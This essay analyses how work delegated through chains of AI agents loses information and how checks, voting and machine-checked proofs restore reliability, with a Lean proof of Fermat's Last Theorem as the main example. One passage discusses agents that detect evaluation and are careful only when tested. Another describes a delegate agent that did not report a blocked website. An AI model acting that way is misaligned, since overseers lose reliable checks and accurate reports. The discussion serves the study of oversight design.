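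This distortion compounds. If each hand-over loses a share *ε* of what the principal wanted, the share lost after *k* hand-overs is 1 − (1 − *ε*)^*k*. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses an illustrative loss of 3%, which grows to 14.1% over five agents and 26.3% over ten. Two hand-overs would lose 5.9%, which is already over the 5% limit if each loss counts as an error, even with a perfect check on the work itself. The book's remedy is to give each agent no more authority than the one above it. This limits the harm an agent can do with a misread brief, but it doesn't restore what the brief left out.

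*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test in which language models build AI agents, measured how often information was lost when one agent handed coding work to another. The second agent sees only what the first writes in each call. In 29 of 292 builds, the first agent had information that the work needed but never passed it on. All 29 were among the 126 builds for tasks with attachments. On compliance reviews, the builds with such a loss averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest. The count covers only details that the researchers could trace, such as the name of a required field, so the true number is probably higher.

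Information also gets lost when agents report back. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which studies AI search, describes an agent that asked another to get GDP figures from the World Bank's website. The site blocked automated visitors, but the second agent didn't report this, so the first kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

Tomašev and colleagues attribute some distortion to a delegate's *zone of indifference*, a term from management theory for the range of instructions it will carry out without question. If that range is wide, a small misunderstanding near the top passes through every level. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge an ambiguous request or refer it to a person, which takes up that person's time. A precaution that takes less of people's time is to send the original request down with every brief, so that each agent can compare its brief with the original.

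The loss also depends on what the instructions are about. *Transmission control through organizational hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and found that managers' control over outputs passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while control over how people behaved showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. The study covered people rather than AI, but the result is a reason to specify what a delegate must produce and say less about how to do the work.

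### Williamson's limit on the size of firms

Economists have long asked how deep a hierarchy can go. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, started from experiments in which people passed a message from one to the next. The message lost content along the way, although each person was satisfied that they had passed on everything important. A manager can oversee only so many people, so a growing firm has to add levels. Williamson argued that the losses at each level eventually outweigh the gain from having more workers.

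Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, sets out the simplest version of the model. Let *a* be the share of the owner's intent that survives each level, *P* the value of one worker's output if nothing is lost, and *w* a worker's wage. Pay rises by a factor *β* with each level up. A firm of depth *d* has *b*^*d* workers, and its profit is

*P* × (*ab*)^*d* − *w* × (*b*^*d* + *b*^(*d*−1) × *β* + … + *β*^*d*).

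The most profitable depth is approximately

*d** = ln[(*w* / *P*) × *b* / (*b* − *β*) × ln *b* / ln(*ab*)] ÷ ln *a*.

Suppose each manager has five subordinates, each level loses 10% of the owner's intent, pay rises by half with each level, and a worker's full output is worth three times the wage. In a deep firm, paying workers and managers costs about 1.43 times a worker's wage per worker, and adding levels hardly changes that. But the value of each worker's output falls by 10% with every level. At depth six, it is 1.59 times the wage, which leaves a profit. At depth seven, it is barely above 1.43 times the wage, and the profit almost disappears. The formula gives a best depth of 6.4, and the best whole number is six.

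The best depth depends heavily on how much of the intent each level preserves. It is three levels if each preserves 80%, but 14 if each preserves 95%, and the firm would then need about six billion workers.

Cheap labour also makes deeper hierarchies profitable, which matters for AI agents. If all wages fall to a tenth, the most profitable depth in the example rises from six levels to 28, where only 5% of the owner's intent survives. The firm still makes money because Williamson's model treats a loss of intent as a loss of quantity, so a worker who follows 5% of the plan produces 5% of the output. That may be reasonable for a factory, but a market report that follows 5% of the request is worthless. Much delegated work will therefore become too inaccurate to use long before extra levels stop being profitable in the model.

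*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates how much information is lost at each tier of AI agents. In its model, agents at the bottom collect the findings a task needs, such as facts or test results. Each agent above them summarizes what it receives, and some findings are lost at every step. When a search returned exactly one result, the research agent in the data used it in its next turn 57% of the time. In a separate set of multi-agent logs, about 94% of briefs from one agent to another led to work that was on target. Multiplying these two rates gives the share of findings that each added tier keeps, about 54%.

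Adding tiers also helps by reducing how much the top agent reads. Whatever it reads stays in its context, the text it works from, including any errors. A single agent working on 10,000 findings reads all of them, while the top agent in a three-tier tree reads about 22 summaries. If 2% of items are wrong, the model's optimum is two tiers (one hand-over between agents) for 100 findings, three tiers (two hand-overs) for 10,000, and only nine tiers for 10¹⁶.

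The 57% is probably too low, because the agent may have ignored a search result it didn't need. It also comes from one agent reading search results, and a delegate's full report may survive better. But the optimum doesn't depend much on this figure. Rong He finds that realistic tasks need more than four tiers only if each tier keeps at least 90% of the findings. A more serious weakness is that the model counts any error in the top agent's context as total failure, which exaggerates the benefit of adding tiers.

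### Whether a limit exists depends on the supervision

Williamson took the loss at each level as given. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, tried to explain it as the result of people working less than they should. In their model, everyone prefers to work less, and supervisors only sometimes find out how much each subordinate worked. Supervisors are employees too, so somebody has to supervise them.

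Calvo and Wellisz show that the height of the hierarchy puts no limit on the size of a firm if employees can't tell when someone is monitoring them, but loss of control may limit it if they can.

A made-up firm shows why there is no limit when checks are unpredictable. Suppose its owner could produce goods worth 100 a week working alone. Anyone supervising five people can check them at random often enough that each produces 90 for a wage of 60. An owner with five workers then makes 5 × 30 = 150. Now suppose the five become supervisors, with five workers each. The 25 workers produce 2,250, the 30 wages come to 1,800, and the owner makes 450. With another level, the owner makes 1,950. Each employee has the same wage and the same chance of being checked as before, so each works just as hard, and the owner still monitors only five people. As Mookherjee explains, profit grows without limit as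 long as the owner earns more by supervising a first level than by working alone (here, 150 rather than 100).

If employees can foresee the checks, they work only while someone is watching. Getting half a week's work from one worker then takes half a week of a supervisor's time. The supervisor also works only while watched, so that supervision takes half a week from the next level up, and so on to the top. An owner with one week available can get half a week's work from each of two workers, however many supervisors are in between. The whole load falls on the owner, as it does under central checking. Unannounced checks remove this limit because one supervisor can then keep several people working.

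Later work hasn't settled whether there is a limit to a firm's size. Yingyi Qian's 1994 model multiplies the workers' output by the effort of every manager above them. According to Mookherjee, this limits the firm's size if nobody can work at full effort, but the limit comes from an unexplained assumption. Goubko and Mishin read the same paper as finding no limit. Even then, collusion may create one, because a supervisor and a worker can agree to hide poor work. Mookherjee describes an example by Datta in which the owner detects collusion when audit reports from successive levels are inconsistent, but inconsistencies become less likely as the firm grows.

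Whether an AI agent can foresee checks matters even if the agent isn't lazy. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can detect when someone is evaluating them. An agent that is careful only when it recognises a test is like an employee who can foresee the checks, and adding more levels of supervisors would not make it careful the rest of the time. Unannounced checks would help, but they would do much less to prevent honest mistakes and misread briefs, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will make the same error whether or not it expects a check.

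## How often should long work be checked, and what do retries cost?

A longer delegated task is more likely to contain a fault because it has more places to go wrong. The principal can wait for the finished work and have the agent start again if it is wrong, or stop the agent along the way and check what it has done so far. Which is better depends on how quickly the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

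The usual measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete is the *time horizon*, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time people took. The 50% time horizon (*T*₅₀) is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person would take, used as a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

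A long task has to be a single coherent piece of work, such as debugging a complex system for 40 hours when each fix exposes a new problem. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The 125 regional sections of the heat-pump report are likewise 125 three-hour tasks.

### Two models of failure

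In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that agents fail at a constant rate, much as radioactive atoms decay. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀) = e^(−*λt*), where *λ* = ln 2 / *T*₅₀.

The *hazard*, *λ*, is the chance of failing per hour of work, given that nothing has gone wrong yet. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete two-hour tasks 25% of the time and four-hour tasks about 6% of the time.

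Gus Hamilton refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*κ*).

If the shape parameter *κ* is 1, the model is the same as Ord's. If *κ* is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the work proceeds. Hamilton estimates *κ* at roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people.

| Task length | Constant hazard (*κ* = 1) | *κ* = 0.7 | *κ* = 0.37 |
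|---|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 × horizon | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 × horizon | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 8 × horizon | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

The two models fit the data about equally well and differ most on very long tasks, where there are few measurements. Ord has since said that Hamilton is probably right.

It is less clear why the risk would fall. Agents may learn a task to some extent as they work on it, as people do. But the data compare success on different tasks rather than following one agent through a single task. If some tasks suit an agent and others don't, the ones it fails drop out early, so the overall risk seems to fall even if the agent never improves. Difficulty also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of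 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A *κ* fitted to the whole range may therefore be a poor guide to work that takes days.

### The verification floor

Suppose a company gives an agent a software job that would take a person 40 hours. A reviewer reads each attempt, rejects it if it is wrong, and has the agent start again until an attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, this takes 1/*S*(*t*) attempts on average. Let *ρ*, which stood for a correlation earlier, now be the length of one review as a share of the task's length. Total review time is then *ρt*/*S*(*t*), which is less than *t* only if

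*S*(*t*) > *ρ*.

In other words, if a review takes 20% as long as the work, the agent has to succeed more than 20% of the time. Otherwise review alone costs more than doing the job by hand, even if the agent is free. Putting Hamilton's curve into this condition gives the shortest horizon that will do, which can be called the *verification floor*:

*T*₅₀ > *t* × (ln 2 / ln(1/*ρ*))^(1/*κ*).

For a 40-hour task with *κ* = 0.7, the floor on the horizon is 12 hours if review takes 20% of the task's length, 7.2 hours if it takes 10%, and 18.2 hours if it takes 30%. With a constant hazard and 20% review, the floor is 17.2 hours. The floor grows in proportion to the task's length, so with *κ* = 0.7 and 20% review, a month's work of 160 hours requires a horizon of 48 hours.

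If each agent run costs another 12% of what the work would cost by hand, the agent has to succeed more than 32% of the time, which requires a horizon of about 20 hours for the 40-hour job.

### Where horizons stand in late 2026

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. With that horizon and *κ* = 0.7, an agent would complete a 40-hour task 5% of the time. A principal would need about 20 attempts and 156 hours of review to get one success, so delegating the job in one piece would make no sense.

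The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, right at the floor. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model, even after raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The analysis also matters more when long tasks are scarce. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

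In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

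In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons had been doubling every four months, though the long-run pace was closer to every seven. Extrapolating from February's 12 hours at those two rates gives roughly 30 to 70 hours by December, but the starting point is uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

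Even the low end of the range, 30 hours, is well above the floor for a 40-hour job. The floor for a month's work is 48 hours, which is in the middle of the range.

These figures apply to self-contained software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Horizons on ordinary work look far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. For September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data and 177 times the 9 minutes or so implied by Google's. With *κ* = 0.7, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes corresponds to a *T*₅₀ of about one hour.

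Some of those internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are, but the gap is still too large to ignore. With 20% review, an agent is worth using on tasks up to about 3.3 times its horizon, so a one-hour horizon allows tasks of a little over three hours. The same model could be well above the floor on a tidy 40-hour programming job and far below it on a week of messy research.

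### Retries that fail again

The calculation so far assumes that every retry has a fresh chance of success, but METR's data on GPT-5, a 2025 model, contradict this. It always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third of tasks. Its first attempt then succeeds 50% of the time overall. If that attempt fails, the task is probably one the agent can't do, so a second attempt succeeds only one time in six, and a third only one time in ten. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 99.9% of the time. Here, the chance of at least one success never exceeds 67%, however many times the agent retries.

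With review at 20% of the task's length, a second attempt isn't worth reviewing, because 20% is more than one in six, so the principal does better to take over after one failure. The principal's expected time is then *ρt* + (1 − *S*(*t*)) × *t*, which is below *t* when *S*(*t*) > *ρ*, as before. The verification floor therefore doesn't depend on independent retries, but the savings above it do. The table shows this for the 40-hour job, with 20% review and *κ* = 0.7.

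| Horizon | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Review hours, with independent retries until one succeeds | Total hours, with one attempt and then work by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01% | about 77,000 | 48 |
| 5 hours | 5% | 156 | 46 |
| 12 hours | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| 16 hours | 27% | 30 | 37 |
| 30 hours | 43% | 19 | 31 |
| 70 hours | 63% | 13 | 23 |

Stopping after one attempt also limits the loss when delegating is a bad choice. With a five-hour horizon, the company loses six hours compared with doing the job itself, instead of 116.

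The assumption that the reviewer reads every failed attempt in full is too pessimistic, because some failures, such as a program that won't start, are obvious within minutes. If rejecting a bad attempt takes a tenth as long as a full review, and retries are independent, the floor for the 40-hour job drops from 12 hours to 3.6. People can often salvage parts of a failed attempt too. But the calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. At the 12-hour floor, 80% of attempts are faulty, so even if review caught 90% of the faulty ones, 29% of accepted attempts would be faulty.

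### Checking before the end

Starting again from the beginning wastes more work than any other part of the procedure. An agent with a constant hazard and a half-life (*T*₅₀) of eight hours completes a 40-hour job one time in 32, so one success takes 1,280 hours of work on average. If somebody checks the work at intervals and saves each version that passes, an error loses only the work done since the last saved version.

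Checking too often wastes time on checks, and checking too rarely wastes work. Let *W* be the amount of work between checks and *v* the cost of one check. Checks cost *v*/*W* per hour of work. A stretch contains an error with probability of about *λW*, and the agent then has to redo all *W* hours, which adds about *λW* per hour of work. The overhead is therefore

*v*/*W* + *λW*.

The overhead is lowest when the two terms are equal, at *W* = √(*v*/*λ*), where it is 2√(*vλ*). With a half-life of eight hours, *λ* is 0.087 per hour. If a check takes 15 minutes, the best interval is 1.7 hours and the overhead is about 29%. The chance that a stretch fails more than once raises it to 33%. The 40-hour job then takes about 53 hours, including just under seven hours of checking.

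Supercomputer operators face the same problem, since long calculations may crash before they finish. In 1974 John Young derived the best interval between saved copies of a calculation as √(2*v*/*λ*), where *v* is the time it takes to save a copy. The extra factor of 2 arises because a crash is obvious at once and on average loses half a stretch of work. A *silent error*, such as a flipped bit that changes a number without stopping the program, goes unnoticed until somebody checks. *Assessing General-Purpose Algorithms to Cope with Fail-Stop and Silent Errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2016) works out the case with both crashes and silent errors. Agents' mistakes are mostly silent. If they were as obvious as crashes, the best interval in the example would be 2.4 hours and the overhead 21%.

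Better agents reduce overhead only by the square root of the increase in their half-life. An agent with four times the half-life needs checks half as often and has half the overhead. Cutting the cost of each check to a quarter also halves the overhead, but it shortens the best interval between checks.

The formula gives an hour of the agent's work the same cost as an hour of the reviewer's time. If the agent's work costs only 12% as much, redoing it is less expensive, and the best interval between checks in the example is about four hours. The fixed 15 minutes per check is also a simplification, since reading four hours' work usually takes longer than reading one hour's. If the time a check took were proportional to the work it covered, the best plan would be to check constantly. But part of that time is fixed, because the reviewer has to stop other work and remember what the job is about,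 however small the piece.

Hamilton's curve seems to be a reason not to split up work, because each piece goes to a fresh agent, and agents are most error-prone when they start. For a 160-hour job and a horizon of 40 hours, with *κ* = 0.7, one agent completes the whole job 16% of the time. If ten agents do 16 hours each without checks, each succeeds 69% of the time, but all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time, about a sixth as often as the single agent.

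Checks between the pieces reverse this result. If a reviewer checks each 16-hour piece and sends back only the ones that fail, ten good pieces take about 14.4 attempts, or 230 hours' worth of work, compared with almost 1,000 for repeating the whole job until it succeeds. If review takes 20% as long as the work, the reviewer spends 46 hours checking pieces. Checking whole attempts would take 199 hours, which is longer than doing the job by hand. These figures again assume that retries are independent. If a piece keeps failing, the reviewer finds out after 16 hours of work and can hand only that piece to a person.

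Unfinished work can be hard to check. A half-built program may not run, and the first half of an analysis may look fine until the second half contradicts it. If a check misses an error, the error is saved along with the work, so going back to the last version that passed doesn't remove it. The principal therefore has to keep several older versions and, on finding an error, work out when it first appeared.

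### Reliability from repetition

Checks and retries work well when a reviewer can recognise a good result. Another approach, which requires no specification beyond the instructions, is to do the same work several times and take the majority answer. John von Neumann analysed this method in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), when computers used vacuum tubes that often failed.

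Suppose three copies of a component each give a wrong signal with probability *η*, independently, and a voting device passes on the majority signal. The majority is wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. An error rate of 10% falls to 2.8%, and one of 1% falls to 0.03%. But von Neumann assumed that the voting device was unreliable too. If it gives the wrong output with probability *ε*, the error rate after the vote is

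*ε* + (1 − 2*ε*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³).

The error rate can't fall below *ε*, however many rounds of voting follow. If *ε* is 1/6 or more, repeated voting eventually leaves only noise. To get around this, von Neumann replaced each wire with a large bundle and treated the signal as whatever most of the wires carried. This made reliability possible but required much more hardware. A machine with 2,500 tubes, each failing once in 200 uses, would need about 14,000 wires in place of each original wire to make only one error in eight hours.

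AI agents can vote with much less overhead, because ordinary software counts the votes and almost never miscounts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that uses this kind of voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that got 99.9% of moves right would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 10,000.

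MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. Each call includes the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and the model returns a single move and the resulting position. The software repeats the call until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format, because they are more likely to be wrong. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and *k* = 3, the system completed the whole puzzle without an error.

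If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the vote picks the right one with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*).

The chance that all *s* steps are right is this number to the power *s*. With *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing the 20-disc puzzle. A lead of four gives a 99% chance and takes an average of just over four calls per move. A puzzle a hundred times as long would need a lead of only five. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, only slightly faster than *s* itself. Without voting, the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of steps.

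This works only because the steps are tiny. If each call covered 100 moves, with the same 99% accuracy per move, only 37% of replies would be entirely right. Voting could lower accuracy if the wrong replies agreed. The right reply could still win if the wrong ones all differed, but each vote would take 100 times as much work. At 1,000 moves per call, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely right.

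The errors also have to be largely independent. Extra votes correct random slips, but they don't help with a position the model misreads every time. If one position in 100,000 were like that, the 20-disc puzzle would contain about ten, and no voting lead would be large enough to correct them. A 95% chance of finishing the puzzle would require no more than about one such position in 20 million. MAKER could meet this standard because its designers supplied the rule for every move, so the model only had to apply it, not work out a strategy.

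Most delegated work doesn't come with such a rule, and two good answers rarely match. In the Towers of Hanoi, two correct calls return the same move, so a program can count them as two votes for it. Two good sections on heat-pump sales in Poland will differ in almost every sentence. Software could compare their sales figures, but somebody would have to decide which section draws the better conclusion.

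## What does a machine-checkable proof attached to the work change?

Voting only works if a program can compare the answers, and review takes a person's time. The delegate can instead hand in evidence along with the work. If the evidence is a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, a short program can check it without information about what the work is for. The delegate does the hard work of finding the proof, and the principal only has to run the checker.

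### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied this idea to software from strangers. An operating system's *kernel* is the program that controls a computer's memory and devices. Some programs run much faster inside the kernel, but a mistake there can damage the whole system. Their scheme, *proof-carrying code*, requires anyone who wants to run a program in the kernel to attach a proof that the program is safe.

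In one example, the kernel keeps a table in which each user has an entry made up of a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both, but it may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The procedure has five steps:

1. The kernel's designer publishes a *safety policy*. This contains a procedure for working out what must be true for a program to be safe, the logical rules that a proof may use, and a *precondition*, which is what the kernel guarantees when the program starts. Here, it guarantees that a certain register holds the address of the user's entry.
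2. The user writes the program. The one in the example has seven instructions and adds 1 to the data word if the tag allows it.
3. The procedure works backwards from the last instruction, collecting the conditions that make each one safe. The result is a single logical statement: whenever the precondition holds, both words are readable, and if the tag isn't zero, the data word is writable.
4. The user runs a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, and attaches the proof it finds.
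5. The kernel works out the statement again from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes it. If so, the kernel can run the program any number of times without further checks.

The kernel computes the statement to be proved from the program it receives, so nobody can get a dangerous program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a different one. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the statement usually changes and the proof no longer matches it, and any altered program that still passes the check is safe.

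The proof checker was about five pages of C code and took 1.4 milliseconds on this example. For the main experiment, Necula and Lee wrote four packet filters, small programs that examine each incoming network message to determine whether an application should receive it.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet (IP) packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
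| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| TCP packets for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The standard method at the time checked every step of a filter as it ran, which made filters about ten times slower. Checking a proof delays the start instead. For the last filter in the table, the time saved in running made up for the delay after 1,200 packets, and the measured network carried about 1,000 packets a second.

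Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, at least 2,000 times as long as checking it. Sometimes the prover could not finish until a programmer gave it another fact about arithmetic. For programs with loops, somebody also had to write a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Necula and Lee wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine, and the kernel could then check the routine's proof in 3.6 milliseconds.

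If the policy and the checker are sound, this check catches every unsafe program. It also rejects safe programs that arrive without a proof, and no method can find a proof for every safe program. A programmer who can't find a proof can add tests to the program, which make it easier to prove safe but slower to run.

When a program carries a machine-checkable proof of its safety, the kernel doesn't have to trust the programmer at all. In the framework of Tomašev and colleagues, an agent signs a statement that it has checked its delegate's work, but Necula and Lee note that someone can sign an unsafe program as easily as a safe one. The receiver must still trust the checker and the safety policy, as Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*. The policy for packet filters covers only safety, so a filter that threw away every packet would pass, and its user would have to discover the problem some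 other way.

### The price of writing proofs

Proofs about larger programs used to take years. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, which took roughly two person-years to design and write. By 2009 its developers had proved that the code met its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, although nine of those went into reusable tools and methods.

AI has made proofs much cheaper, and the clearest prices come from mathematics. *Formalising* mathematics means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step, usually in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalise a graduate textbook of about 500 pages. The agents wrote 130,000 lines of Lean in a week for about $100,000, and the researchers estimate that human experts would have cost at least as much.

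At the same price per line, a proof as long as seL4's, about 200,000 lines, would cost about $150,000. This rough estimate may be too low, because the textbook already contained complete arguments for the agents to translate, whereas the seL4 team had to work out for itself what stays true while the kernel runs. It may also be too high, because the agents used Claude 4.5 Opus, a model from 2025.

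The cost also depends on how agents work. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) had AI agents formalise one theorem from a geometry textbook. Their Claude usage would have cost about $13,000 at list prices, though they paid only for a $200 subscription. About $10,000 of the list-price total was for text the model had already processed, because the agents reloaded their working files at every step.

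### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is one of the largest tests so far of how deep such work can go. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, which Wiles took a year to repair.

In September 2026, Anthropic released a complete 13-million-line proof that a computer can check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days in August, generating about six billion *tokens* (pieces of words). People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes told the agents what to work on first, but contributed no other mathematics.

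Ilin and Nugent use a rate of $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus. At that rate, the output alone would cost $450,000. The total would be at least four times that if the agents reloaded files as often as Ilin and Nugent's did.

The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful one used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, describes it as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs, with Fermat's theorem at the top. An agent can prove a statement outright or show that it follows from simpler statements, which then become tasks for other agents. Agents take work from a shared list, and no agent is in charge of another. But their results depend on one another as in a delegation tree, because each theorem relies on the ones below it. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems.

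Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several rounds of checking:

- During the run, Prove2Me checked each proof separately, against only the statements of the theorems directly below it.
- The next morning, the team rechecked all 29,511 proofs outside the platform.
- A day later, the team built the whole tree as one Lean project. The build fails if any proof is missing or if the final theorem relies on anything beyond Lean's three standard *axioms*, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.
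- A tool called comparator confirmed that the final theorem matched a reference statement. It also replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs (unrelated to an operating system's kernel).
- A separately written kernel called nanoda accepted every step too.

Checking each proof separately can miss circular reasoning. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, both proofs pass, but together they establish neither A nor B. Building the whole tree rules this out, because Lean accepts a theorem only after accepting the theorems its proof uses.

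A full build takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores, or about 69 seconds of one core's time per theorem. If an hour on one core costs five cents, the build costs about $28. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat it, but few people have one. Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the same theorem, to look at the proof, but Buzzard's machine ran out of memory. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, Buzzard wouldn't vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided temporary access to a machine that could build it.

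### Why depth did no harm

With ordinary checks, a tree of this size would almost certainly contain errors. Under the 90% check from earlier, 1.1% of accepted pieces are faulty, which would mean about 320 faulty theorems among 29,511. For a 95% chance that every theorem was sound, the faulty share would have to be below one in 575,000.

A false theorem can't get into the tree this way. Each proof shows that a statement is true if the statements directly below it are true. The statements at the bottom rest on Mathlib, the community's library of checked mathematics, and on the axioms. If those are sound, everything above them is true, however many levels there are. If an agent writes a false statement, nobody can prove it, so the effort spent trying is wasted and everything that depends on the statement stays unfinished until somebody finds another route.

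The same goes for misread instructions. In the heat-pump report, a brief that left out ground-source pumps led to incomplete figures. On Prove2Me, by contrast, an agent that proves a weaker statement than its parent needs has done correct but useless work, because the parent's proof will fail. Badly chosen definitions can't weaken the result either, since the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions.

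The person at the top also doesn't need to trust any agent in between. Central checking overwhelmed the person in the earlier examples, but it is possible here because a machine does it, and $28 is little compared with the cost of writing the proof.

The agents checked one another's work mainly to avoid wasting time. Before anyone tried to prove a statement, other agents usually reviewed whether it was true. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma (a minor theorem that helps to prove a larger one). Before anyone had tried to use it in a proof, another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about.

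That evening, about an hour and a half before the final theorem was complete, an agent rechecked its approval of a lemma after another agent objected. It found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation and decided to post a correction. An agent had caught the same kind of mistake in its own work less than three hours earlier.

A missed error can be quick to fix. On the ninth day, the agents found at 10:10 a.m. that one statement was false, and by 12:54 p.m. they had corrected it and finished the whole branch above it. In a tree like this, a better reviewer reduces the effort the work takes, whereas in the heat-pump report it would reduce the number of errors in the result.

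### Bugs in the checker

All this depends on Lean. A flaw in Lean could affect every proof in the tree at once, like an inaccurate database that all the agents use. Adding levels would neither remove the flaw nor make it much worse.

The security company Trail of Bits found a flaw in Lean that seems to allow a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that Lean had two versions of a function that extracts part of a text string. Given an impossibly distant position, the version used in Lean's proofs returned an empty string, while the compiled version, which runs on the processor, returned the whole string. Together, they "prove" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

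This didn't threaten the real proof, because the trick works only if the author tells Lean to trust the results of compiled code. Lean lists that trust as an extra axiom, and Anthropic's build allows only the standard three. Lean's kernel wasn't at fault, but the flaw could mislead someone who saw Lean's tick marks and didn't look at the list of axioms. Lean's developers merged a fix for the more dangerous part within about three hours of the report and corrected the remaining mismatch five days later.

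A bug from July 2026 was more serious because it was in the kernel. Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it with no steps missing. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after someone reported the bug, according to their account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

According to the release notes from Lean (2026), comparator didn't protect against this bug. The nanoda kernel didn't have this bug, but it had another, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both. Lean's *Comparator* treats nanoda as optional, so many people who check a proof will use only one kernel.

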